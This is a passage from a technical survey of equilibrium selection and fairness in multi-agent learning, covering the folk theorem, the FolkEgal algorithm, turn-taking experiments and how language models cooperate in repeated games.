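| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People who played other people averaged 6.93, and only the fair agent's games came close to this. Its human partners scored higher than people usually do with each other, but the agent scored about half a point less than the self-play learner. An owner who cares only about the agent's own score would have no reason to deploy it.

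We can't tell from these results whether Nash bargaining is a good rule for choosing training opponents, because the fair and cooperative agents' opponents were chosen by other rules. The cooperative agent trained against all existing policies equally often, and the fair agent trained against a correlated equilibrium chosen to spread its probability as evenly as possible. Both agents used the Nash product when they searched ahead during play, rating each line of play by the product of both players' scores instead of by their own score.

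The agents' scores against each other show that the selection problem reappears when owners choose which agent to deploy.

| | Partner is the self-play learner | Partner is the cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play learner** | 4.85, 4.85 | 7.05, 5.63 |
| **Cooperative agent** | 5.63, 7.05 | 6.67, 6.67 |

If these are the only two options, the owners are playing chicken. Each prefers to deploy the self-play learner if the other deploys the cooperative agent, and the cooperative agent if the other deploys the self-play learner. Training one agent to maximise the Nash product doesn't give the other owner a reason to do the same.

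### Phi-Actor-Critic

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to look for the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff. It relies on swap regret, which measures how much an agent would have gained by switching to a different action every time it played a given one. If no agent has any swap regret on average, the agents' joint play is a correlated equilibrium. Training therefore aims to maximise the sum of the agents' Q-values while keeping each agent's regret below a limit.

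A central network predicts each agent's Q-value and its regret for every alternative action, so the game doesn't have to be replayed with each alternative. Each agent also has a penalty weight, which rises when its regret exceeds the limit and falls when its regret is below it. A higher weight makes training put more emphasis on removing the regret and less on the total. Training begins with penalty-free exploration, because the network can't estimate regret for actions the agents have never tried. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

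In small repeated games, the method reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, balanced play in chicken, and stag in the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, so either the agents learned to respond to earlier defections, or the regret limit was loose enough to allow cooperation despite the gain from defecting.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Harvest, in which apples grow back faster where more apples remain. They compared it with MAPPO and QMIX, two standard training methods without a regret limit. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all agents get the same amount.

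| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

Phi-Actor-Critic harvested about 15% more than MAPPO but divided the harvest less equally, as one might expect from a method that maximises the total. Its lead on the combined score is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.6 across MAPPO's five runs.

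In the pursuit game simple_tag, Phi-Actor-Critic had a mean reward of 12.6, far below MAPPO's 227.7. The gap between its agents' regrets was also much smaller, at 54 compared with MAPPO's 2,192, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of winner-takes-all behaviour. When they removed the regret limit, which is supposed to select the equilibrium, the mean reward fell only from 12.6 to 10.9, well within the variation between runs. Removing a separate feature, which steers agents towards actions they regret not having taken, roughly quadrupled total regret and made it vary enormously between runs.

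Lee and colleagues argue that limiting each agent's regret also makes outcomes fairer, because an agent that always yields will have high regret. But an agent has no regret in any exact equilibrium, however unequal, including B,B in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and, in chicken, agent 1 always swerving while agent 2 goes straight. A regret limit can rule out unstable outcomes, but the choice between (4,1) and (2,2) depends on the sum of payoffs, which is higher for (4,1).

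### Criteria compared under one algorithm

A fair comparison between criteria changes the criterion and keeps everything else the same. Few experiments do this.

| Method | Criteria compared | Criteria not tried |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated-Q learning | Utilitarian, egalitarian, republican, libertarian | Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| Population-based training | Nash, utilitarian, and rules without a welfare function | Egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
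| Learning rules in each state | Utilitarian, log-linear learning | Egalitarian, Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| Phi-Actor-Critic | Utilitarian only | All others |

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 16 solvers on 12 benchmark games. In Sheriff, a game about smuggling and bribes, the Nash and utilitarian solvers both reached much higher totals than most of the others. But the egalitarian criterion and the Nash solution appear in separate lines of work, so these experiments can't show how the two differ in the same game.

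*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a framework that would make such a comparison easy. Its training objective can be the smallest payoff, the product of payoffs or a generalised Gini function, which adds up the payoffs with larger weights for worse-off agents. With two agents, the Gini function amounts to the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

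Designers can also apply a criterion after training, by choosing among finished agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares the total and the Nash product as criteria for this choice. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, the learners with the largest total harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash score of 65. The learners with the best Nash score harvested 1,353 apples and scored 270. Choosing by Nash score therefore reduced the harvest by less than 4% and made the division far more even.

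The Nash score did worse in Commons Harvest, a game about not exhausting a shared supply of apples. Selecting by it favoured settings that made one group of learners equal by reducing their harvest to that of ordinary learners with no social preferences. In a third game, Escape Room with seven agents, selecting by the score led to a setting that reached 72% of the best possible total, rather than a more productive one that left the poorest agent with a loss.

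## Fair outcomes sustained by repeated play

Agents that share a road or a loading bay usually meet many times, so each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. This lets them take turns and enforce agreements that neither would keep in a single meeting. Repetition therefore makes fair outcomes easier to reach, but it also adds many equilibria to choose from.

### The folk theorem

Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, use this version of the prisoner's dilemma as an example:

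| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, with or without a shared signal. Mutual defection gives each agent its security value of 0.3.

If the agents play this game endlessly and care about their average payoffs, there are many more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, any average payoffs are possible in equilibrium if some schedule of joint actions produces them and each agent gets more than its security value.

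*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) gives the standard argument. The agents agree on a repeating schedule that produces the payoffs. If one departs from it, the other switches permanently to the strategy that holds the deviator to its security value. The deviator may gain in one round but loses in every later round, so it does worse over an endless game.

In the example, the agents do better by taking turns being exploited than by always cooperating, which gives them 0.8 each per round. Suppose that in every 35 rounds, agent 1 cooperates while agent 2 defects 18 times, and they swap roles the other 17 times. Agent 1 then gets 18 × 0.1 + 17 × 1.8 = 32.4, and agent 2 gets 18 × 1.8 + 17 × 0 = 32.4. Each agent averages 0.926 per round, which Tossou and colleagues round down to 23/25, or 0.92. No other schedule gives both agents more, so this is the egalitarian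 choice.

Maximising the sum would have agent 1 cooperate and agent 2 defect in every round, for a total of 1.9. Agent 1 would get 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 it can guarantee itself, so no threat could make it accept. If the designer requires at least 0.3 for each agent, the utilitarian schedule uses this joint action in 15 rounds out of 17 and the reverse in the other two. Agent 1 then gains nothing over its guaranteed 0.3, while agent 2 gets 1.59. The egalitarian schedule has a total of 1.85, so fairness in this game reduces the total by less than 3% from the maximum.

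Mild threats are enough to sustain the egalitarian schedule. Suppose the agents alternate and later rounds count for less. An agent whose turn it is to be exploited could get 0.3 by defecting, but would then lose all its future turns at 1.8. Both agents keep to the schedule as long as each round counts at least a fifth as much as the one before.

The same threats can enforce much worse agreements. A schedule that leaves agent 1 with 0.31 is also an equilibrium, and so is one in which the agents cooperate only in every tenth round. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where alternating between concerts is stable without threats, the threats mostly add bad equilibria, such as one in which the agents go to different concerts half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75. Because the folk theorem implies that almost any division can be stable, a selection criterion becomes more necessary.

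### Turn-taking

Agents can take turns without a mediator or a shared coin if they count the rounds and agree on who goes first. Going first is a small advantage if later rounds count for less. In the symmetric bargaining problem, where the concerts give (3,2) and (2,3), strict alternation with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the agent that goes first 2.53 per round and the other 2.47.

Equal shares over time can still be unfair if the turns come at the wrong times. A delivery company that had a loading bay for one month and not the next would get half the use, but it might go out of business in the second month. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures when agents win as well as how much. Its standard is perfect alternation, in which each of *n* agents wins exactly once in any *n* consecutive games. Repeating the sequence A, B, B, A gives two agents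 equal shares but does not meet this standard, because each agent sometimes wins twice in a row.

In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents raced to a single prize. An agent that arrived alone got 100, agents that tied each got a small share, and if all of them tied, none got anything. Each agent learned separately and could see who had won the previous game. On a scale where perfect alternation scores 1, two learners scored 0.32, while two agents acting at random scored 0.49. Five learners scored 0.06, compared with 0.24 for random play. Yet the five learners would have appeared to do well on a conventional fairness measure, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest, where they scored 0.96. The researchers think the learners fail partly because an agent that lets another win gets nothing for it until several games later.

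Similarly, GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, rarely discovered turn-taking in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, according to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025). Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The usual measure of regret can also mislead, because it assumes that the partner would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. Suppose two agents always cooperate because each would punish a defection. If the partner's moves are held fixed, defecting would have scored higher, so each agent seems to have made a mistake in every round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give an example in which two learners that minimise this kind of regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each. With tit-for-tat, which starts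 by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, they would get 0.6.

An alternative measure of regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned if it had moved differently and its partner had reacted to those moves. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret, and agents that minimise it can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. But an agent can't always keep this regret low against partners with unlimited memory. For example, a partner that never forgives an early defection gives a learner no chance to recover.

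### FolkEgal

A designer can compute a fair schedule instead of relying on agents to discover one. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) used the folk theorem to find equilibria of repeated two-player games given as payoff tables. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the approach to repeated Markov games. Each round is a whole Markov game that always starts in the same state and continues after each step with a fixed probability. Listing every policy in a payoff table would be impractical, because even the number of policies without memory or randomness grows exponentially with the number of states.

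Their algorithm, FolkEgal, looks for the egalitarian outcome, with gains measured from the security values:

1. For each agent, solve the game in which the other agent tries only to hurt it. This gives the agent's security value, its best defence, and the attack that the other agent can later use as a threat.
2. Find the best outcome for agent 1 if agent 2 does everything it can to help, and the best outcome for agent 2 if agent 1 helps.
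3. If agent 1 gains less than agent 2 even in agent 1's best outcome, choose that outcome. Do the same with the agents swapped.
4. Otherwise, start from the two best outcomes. Find weights on the agents' gains that give both outcomes the same weighted total, then find the outcome with the largest weighted total. If it beats the current two, it replaces the one that favours the same agent. Repeat until nothing beats them or the result is accurate enough.
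5. Alternate between the two remaining outcomes in the proportion that equalises the gains, and use the attacks from step 1 as threats.

If the agents have almost nothing to gain from cooperating, the algorithm tells both to play defensively instead.

Suppose the available outcomes give agents 1 and 2 gains of (1,10), (6,8), (9,4) and (10,0). The search starts from (1,10) and (10,0). Weighting the agents' gains by 10 and 9 gives both outcomes a total of 100, while (6,8) has the highest total, 132. Since (6,8) favours agent 2, it replaces (1,10). Weights of 2 and 1 then give (6,8) and (10,0) a total of 20, while (9,4) has the highest total, 22. Since (9,4) favours agent 1, it replaces (10,0). Weights of 4 and 3 give (6,8) and (9,4) a total of 48, and no outcome has a higher total. Playing (6,8) in five rounds out of seven and (9,4) in the other two gives each agent an average gain of about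 6.86.

Each search step is manageable because maximising a weighted total is a problem for a single decision-maker who controls both agents. The search needs few steps because any better outcome must lie inside a triangle on a graph with agent 1's gain on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical. Each of the two current outcomes had the largest weighted total for some earlier weights, so no available outcome lies beyond a certain line through it. These two lines and the line joining the outcomes form the triangle.

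The new outcome has the largest total under the new weights, so no outcome lies beyond the line through it parallel to the triangle's base. That line cuts off the top of the triangle and leaves a smaller triangle on each side of the new outcome. The agents' gains are equal along a diagonal line that passes through only one of these smaller triangles, so the algorithm can ignore the other.

Munoz de Cote and Littman prove that the remaining triangle has at most half the area of the old one. (It actually has at most a quarter. If the new outcome is a fraction *x* of the way up the old triangle, the remaining triangle has *x* times the old height and at most 1 − *x* times the old base, and *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 1/4.) The egalitarian outcome can still improve by at most the square root of twice the remaining area. If the area starts at 10,000, this limit falls below 0.01 after 28 halvings.

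Finding the best Nash equilibrium of a single game is NP-hard, but repetition makes the problem easier. By alternating between outcomes, players can reach average payoffs that lie between those of the individual outcomes, and threats can sustain any of these averages that gives each player more than their security value. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to search through separate equilibria. The same reweighting should also work for the Nash bargaining solution, which Munoz de Cote and Littman mention as another reasonable target.

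### FolkEgal in grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five grid games. An agent gains 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move (10 in the asymmetric game). The round ends as soon as either agent reaches a goal, so both score only if they arrive at the same time. They compared FolkEgal with correlated-equilibrium value iteration, which applies the selection step of correlated-Q learning to a game with known rules.

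| Game | Correlated equilibrium | Total | FolkEgal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 165.6 | 82.8, 82.8 | 165.6 |
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 132.0 | 83.6, 83.6 | 167.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 93.0 | 88.8, 88.8 | 177.6 |
| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 138.3 | 78.7, 78.7 | 157.4 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 74.2 | 37.2, 37.2 | 74.4 |

Chicken resembles grid game 2 from the correlated-Q experiments. In the correlated equilibrium, one agent again takes the middle square every time while the other tries to get through a barrier. Under FolkEgal, the agent that takes the middle square walks to a spot beside the goal and waits so both can enter together. The agents take turns in this role because the detour slightly lowers the payoff of the agent that makes it. The waiting agent could step into the goal alone and get about 88, a one-time gain of about 5, but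 the other agent would then hold it to 43.7 in later rounds, a loss of about 40 per round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can head for a nearby shared goal or for its own goal one step further away. Heading for the shared goal is better whatever the other agent does, but if both try, only one gets there first. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both agents to their own goals. FolkEgal instead found a slightly better plan, in which one agent goes to the shared goal but waits outside until the other is ready to score. The agents alternate between payoffs of (89.3, 88.3) and (88.3, 89.3).

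The fair schedule also has a much higher total in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and a somewhat higher one in the compromise game, where neither agent can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. FolkEgal does better because its threats make it safe for one agent to wait for the other. The egalitarian criterion does not explain the higher totals, since the utilitarian, egalitarian and republican versions of the correlated-equilibrium method differ only in their criterion and gave identical results. A utilitarian algorithm with the same threats could presumably have reached totals at least as high.

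The asymmetric game comes closer to testing the criterion. FolkEgal plays the correlated-equilibrium outcome, (32.1, 42.1), about nine-tenths of the time and (85, −10) the rest. The second outcome has only a slightly higher total, so the agents can shift payoff between them almost one for one, and equalising their payoffs barely lowers the total. Maximising the sum over these two outcomes would leave agent 2 with −10, although it could get zero by standing still.

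### Learning a fair schedule when payoffs are unknown

FolkEgal requires the payoffs in advance. Tossou and colleagues consider agents that don't know the payoffs at the start and receive random rewards. After each round, both agents see both actions and both rewards. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned if the two had played the egalitarian solution from the start. The learning algorithm has to keep this regret small for both agents.

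The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each joint action's average rewards and plans as if every average were at the top of its range. An egalitarian solution never needs more than two joint actions, so the algorithm can check every pair. It replans whenever the number of times the agents have played some joint action doubles. After *T* rounds, each agent's regret is at most of order *T*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and Tossou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The average regret per round shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. For a single learner choosing between actions, regret is typically of order √*T*, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average.

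Learning is slower here because a tiny change in the payoffs can completely change the egalitarian solution. In one example, agent 1 gets 0.5 from every joint action. One joint action gives agent 2 a payoff of 1, and all the others give it 0.5. Both security values are 0.5, and since agent 1 can't gain anything, the tie-break in favour of agent 2 selects (0.5, 1). Now suppose one of the other joint actions gives both agents 0.51 instead. Agent 1 can gain only from that action, so the egalitarian solution switches to (0.51, 0.51), which raises agent 1's payoff by 0.01 and lowers agent 2's by 0.49.

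Agents that don't know whether this extra ε exists can lose reward either by ignoring it or by testing for it. If they ignore it and it does exist, agent 1 loses ε in every round, or ε*T* over *T* rounds. To test for it, they have to try the joint action about 1/ε² times, and agent 2 loses about half a unit each time. The two losses are similar in size when ε is about 1/*T*^(1/3), and both are then of order *T*^(2/3). With a million rounds, the hardest ε is about 0.01, and the losses are in the thousands either way.

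The algorithm handles this by allowing a small departure from the egalitarian solution. The agents play a joint action that gives one of them a large gain if the other stays within a small tolerance of its egalitarian payoff. The tolerance shrinks as they learn more. Allowing this departure also softens the usual max-min requirement of large sacrifices in return for small gains.

In *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020) compared the algorithm with a simpler one that explores for a fixed period and then commits to a plan. Over 100,000 rounds, the simpler method's regret grew in proportion to time on a game like the one above, and it did worse on a variant of rock-paper-scissors too. But the algorithm guarantees a fair outcome only when both agents run it. Against any other opponent, an agent aims only for its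 security value. The paper leaves open whether agents can learn the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equally well.

### Three or more agents

With three agents, it can be hard to work out how severely two of them can punish the third. Borgs and colleagues prove this with a game based on colouring a network. Agents 1 and 2 each name a node and one of three colours. Agent 3 chooses one of them and guesses which node it named. Agent 3 wins if the guess is right, or if the other two contradict each other by giving one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour. If some colouring of the *n* nodes avoids all such contradictions, agents 1 and 2 can follow it, pick nodes at random, and limit agent 3's chance of winning to 1/*n*. If no such colouring exists, agent 3 can always get a slightly higher chance. Anyone who could compute the worst punishment could therefore tell whether the network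 has a valid colouring, which is an NP-hard problem.

Avoiding the worst punishment doesn't make it easy to find an equilibrium of a repeated game either. Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a third agent, the kibitzer, who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. The kibitzer then receives, out of that player's payoff, whatever the switch would have gained. The two original players can keep the kibitzer's payoff at zero only by playing an equilibrium of the original game, so finding any equilibrium of the repeated three-player game is at least as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once.

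These results assume that the punishers randomise independently. The problem becomes easy again if they can coordinate their punishment, and even without that, algorithms often solve it quickly in practice, according to *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024). To coordinate, the punishers must share a signal that the deviator can't see. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, achieve this with encryption. After a deviation, the punishers use their moves in the game to exchange a secret number, which the deviator can't decode from those moves in a reasonable time. The punishers then use the number to generate the same apparently random sequence, and coordinate by following it.

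### Credible threats

Halpern and colleagues note that the basic folk theorem relies on threats that are arguably empty, because punishing someone may also hurt the punisher. The problem doesn't arise in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because the agents hold each other to their security values by playing the mixed equilibrium, and neither gains by departing from it. Similarly, neither player gains by departing from mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

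The problem of credibility does arise if agent 2 has the harmful action described earlier, which gives payoffs of (−2, −0.5) whatever agent 1 does. After a deviation, agent 2 would rather skip the punishment than keep hurting itself. The usual remedy is to punish for a limited time and resume cooperation only if the punishment is carried out, which gives the punisher a reason to do it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) recounts that, with average payoffs, requiring threats to be credible doesn't shrink the range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows.

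The harmful action also changes which outcome FolkEgal selects as fair, because it lowers agent 1's security value to −2. FolkEgal now sends the agents to Stravinsky in every round, where before it sent them to Bach in two rounds out of nine. This happens even if agent 2 never uses the harmful action. A designer who objects to this can keep the threats for enforcement but measure the gains from a baseline other than the security values.

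### Punishment by mistake

The folk theorem's argument assumes that agents can see whether the others kept to the agreement. A fixed schedule makes this easy, because any departure is immediately visible. Departures are harder to detect if the agreement requires an agent to randomise, since one unexpected action is weak evidence, and harder still if the agents are learning and their behaviour keeps changing.

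A false alarm can end cooperation for good if agents punish defection permanently. Suppose two agents get 1 each per round from cooperating and 0 from mutual defection, and after each cooperative round there is a 1% chance that one of them wrongly believes the other has defected. If they punish forever, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average and never returns, so their long-run average payoff is zero. If they punish for two rounds and then resume cooperating, they average 0.98. Two rounds are still enough to deter an agent that could gain 1 by defecting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 defected permanently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after a single defection by its partner.

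Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but a single mistake can set off repeated defections. If one agent defects by accident, the other copies it in the next round, the first then copies that, and they keep taking turns defecting. If defecting against a cooperator pays 2 and the cooperator gets −1, each agent averages 0.5 per round, instead of the 1 from mutual cooperation, until another accident interrupts the pattern.

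In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché (2020) built learning agents that punish for a limited time. Each agent learns one policy that maximises the sum of rewards and another that minimises its partner's reward. It uses the second policy when a statistical test indicates that the partner's recent actions don't fit those of a cooperative learner.

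This approach was tested in a game where two agents collect coloured coins. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents using the approach learned to take only coins of their own colour, which ordinary learners did not. When paired with an ordinary learner, an agent using the approach punished the learner successfully but got very low payoffs itself.

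An agent using the test could also mistake cooperation for defection. There are often several equally good routes to a coin, and the agent would treat its partner as a defector for taking one it didn't expect. Clifton and Riché avoided this by training the agents to keep their choices fairly random, so that no good route looked like defection. That works when the routes are equally good for everyone, but an agent could still punish a partner that was cooperating according to a different selection criterion.

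## What agents settle on when no criterion is set

Most learning agents have no criterion for choosing among equilibria. Their designers reward each agent only for its own results. In a game with several equilibria, these agents usually still settle on one, but which one depends on factors that have little to do with welfare or fairness, such as where learning started and how fast each agent learns.

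### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. One standard learning method, policy gradient, repeatedly adjusts an agent's strategy in the direction that would raise its expected reward if its partners' strategies stayed the same.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, let *p* and *q* again be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play Bach. Agent 1's expected payoff rises with *p* at the rate 6*q* − 2, and agent 2's rises with *q* at the rate 3*p* − 2. Agent 1 therefore moves towards Bach when agent 2 plays it more than a third of the time, but agent 2 moves towards Bach only when agent 1 plays it more than two thirds of the time. Suppose each update changes each agent's probability by a tenth of that agent's rate.

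| Updates | *p*, *q* from even odds | *p*, *q* from 40% Bach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.79, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.10 |
| End | 1, 1 (both play B) | 0, 0 (both play S) |

In both runs, each agent first moves towards its own favourite. In the first, agent 1's probability of choosing Bach passes two thirds while agent 2's is still above one third, so agent 2 turns back towards Bach. In the second, agent 2's probability falls below one third after a single update, and agent 1 soon turns towards Stravinsky. If every starting point is equally likely and the steps are small, the agents end up at Bach 55% of the time and at Stravinsky 45% of the time. They never reach the fair coin flip between the two because they have no shared signal.

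Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how fast each one learns as well as where they start. Suppose agent 2's designer triples its rewards, which leaves its preferences unchanged but makes its updates three times as large. If both agents start at even odds, agent 2's probability of choosing Bach falls below one third before agent 1's reaches two thirds, and both end up at Stravinsky. A higher learning rate for agent 2 would have the same effect. The outcome therefore depends on the units of the payoffs, as it does under the utilitarian criterion, even though nobody decided to add payoffs.

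Learners also tend to end up at safe equilibria. In van Damme's stag hunt, where hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, 22% of starting points lead to both players hunting stag.

The same tendency can work against a fair equilibrium. Suppose the Stravinsky tickets are expensive, so that an agent who goes there alone loses 2, while one who goes to Bach alone still loses nothing. The payoffs at B,B and S,S don't change. If the disagreement point is staying at home, with payoffs of (0,0), all four criteria select the same equilibria as before. But learners now reach S,S from only 20% of starting points, down from 45%, because they also react to the mismatches they go through on the way, while the criteria compare only the equilibria.

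### Anticipating the partner's learning

An ordinary policy-gradient learner does not account for its partner's learning. Opponent-aware learners estimate how their current behaviour will change their partner's next updates. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps agents enter the basin of a better equilibrium. Its method, Meta-MAPG, adds two corrections to the ordinary update, one for the agent's own future learning and one for its partner's. The table shows how many of the 100 runs of each version ended in cooperation.

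| Version | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Partner-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

Anticipating the partner accounts for the whole improvement in the stag hunt. It raised the share of starting points that led to stag from 27.0% to 42.6% on a grid of 441. This correction switched 72 starting points to stag, mostly near the border between the basins, and switched none away from stag. Ordinary learners with equally large updates reached stag only 27.2% of the time, so larger updates don't explain the gain. A stronger correction raised the share to 62.8%.

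The partner correction doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can move the agents slightly away from the one they were meant to reach. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose using it early and then phasing it out. This made no measurable difference in the stag hunt, where 42.5% of runs succeeded with the phase-out and 41.25% without it.

The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the partner correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but nearly all of that average came from a single run that scored 117. The median was zero for every method.

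Shcherbinin and colleagues use a criterion only to decide which runs count as successes. The correction doesn't refer to the criterion, and it helps only if anticipating the partner happens to push both agents towards the chosen equilibrium. This happens in the stag hunt because each hunter wants the other to hunt stag.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the corrections push in opposite directions. In a simple version, each agent looks one update ahead and expects its partner to change its probability by a quarter of the relevant rate. If the agents are at different concerts, agent 1 could raise its payoff at a rate of 2 by moving towards Stravinsky, but it expects to gain at a rate of 3 by holding out, since agent 2 should then move towards Bach. Agent 2 could likewise gain at a rate of 1 by moving towards Bach, but expects to gain at a rate of 3 by holding out. Two such learners that start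 at even odds end up at different concerts and stay there with payoffs of zero, whereas ordinary learners would both have gone to Bach.

### Inflexible partners

An agent that doesn't learn can do very well against one that does. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) pairs ordinary reinforcement learners with two kinds of simulated people. Both kinds follow prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. The "aware human" knows the payoffs, assumes that its partner will adapt to whatever it does, and never learns. The "learning human" starts without this knowledge and learns from experience.

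In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), the aware human got its favourite concert against every learner. It always played its favourite, so the learner could get 2 by giving in or nothing by resisting. But two aware humans went to different concerts every time and got nothing. In chicken, two of them crashed in every round, losing 10 each.

This gives owners a reason to deploy inflexible agents, but if both owners do so, both lose. It also fits the gradient example, where the agents settled on the faster learner's favourite because that learner was the first to be nearly committed.

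The results for learning humans are mixed. In two of the three versions without memory, they mostly gave in to other learners but still played their own favourite about 10% of the time. That reduced their average payoff from 2 to about 1.8 and their partner's from 3 to about 2.7. Waldner and colleagues think these agents had learned to rate both options as good, so the difference between them seemed small. In chicken without memory, the learning human did better than the ordinary learner in two of the three versions.

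With a memory of the last two rounds, both agents in several pairs played Bach about half the time. That frequency is consistent with perfect turn-taking, which would give each agent an average payoff of 2.5, and with independent coin tosses, which would give each 1.25.

### Language models and turn-taking

Language models bring habits from their training to a game, so they can coordinate without learning anything new. In an early experiment, published as a preprint in 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (10,7) and (7,10). GPT-4 had trouble taking turns, even with a partner that simply alternated, but it did better when told to predict the partner's move before choosing.

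Alternating is the obvious fair solution. Over ten rounds it gives each agent 85, while always playing the first option gives one agent 100 and the other 70. In both cases the agents match in every round and earn the same total, so neither the matching rate nor the total payoff shows whether they shared fairly. Agents that play the mixed equilibrium match only 48% of the time and can expect about 41 each over the ten rounds.

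*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the same payoffs in a much larger study, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The models saw the full history and knew the number of rounds, so they had the information they needed to take turns. In the six coordination games taken together, the models' choices matched in 62% to 85% of rounds, with little difference between developers or generations.

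These figures show that newer models match fairly often, not that they have learned to alternate. Only two of the six games are versions of Bach or Stravinsky. The others are two stag hunts, a game of picking the obvious option, and matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option or alternating, so their results show how well they adapt to a partner but not what two of them would settle on together.

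The models differed far more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. The table shows results from ten such games.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

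Claude Opus 4.6 usually rewarded cooperation and punished defection, which can sustain a cooperative equilibrium in a repeated game. Gemini 3 Pro did the same until the last round, when its partner could no longer punish it. GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected.

Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano but rising from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. An owner who upgrades an agent's model may therefore move the agent to a different equilibrium without having chosen either one.

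### Coordinating without history or messages

Turn-taking isn't possible if the agents meet only once. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play single rounds without communicating. Each model knew its partner was a copy of itself. The researchers scored the pairs by their total payoff, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 for the best possible total and −1 for the worst.

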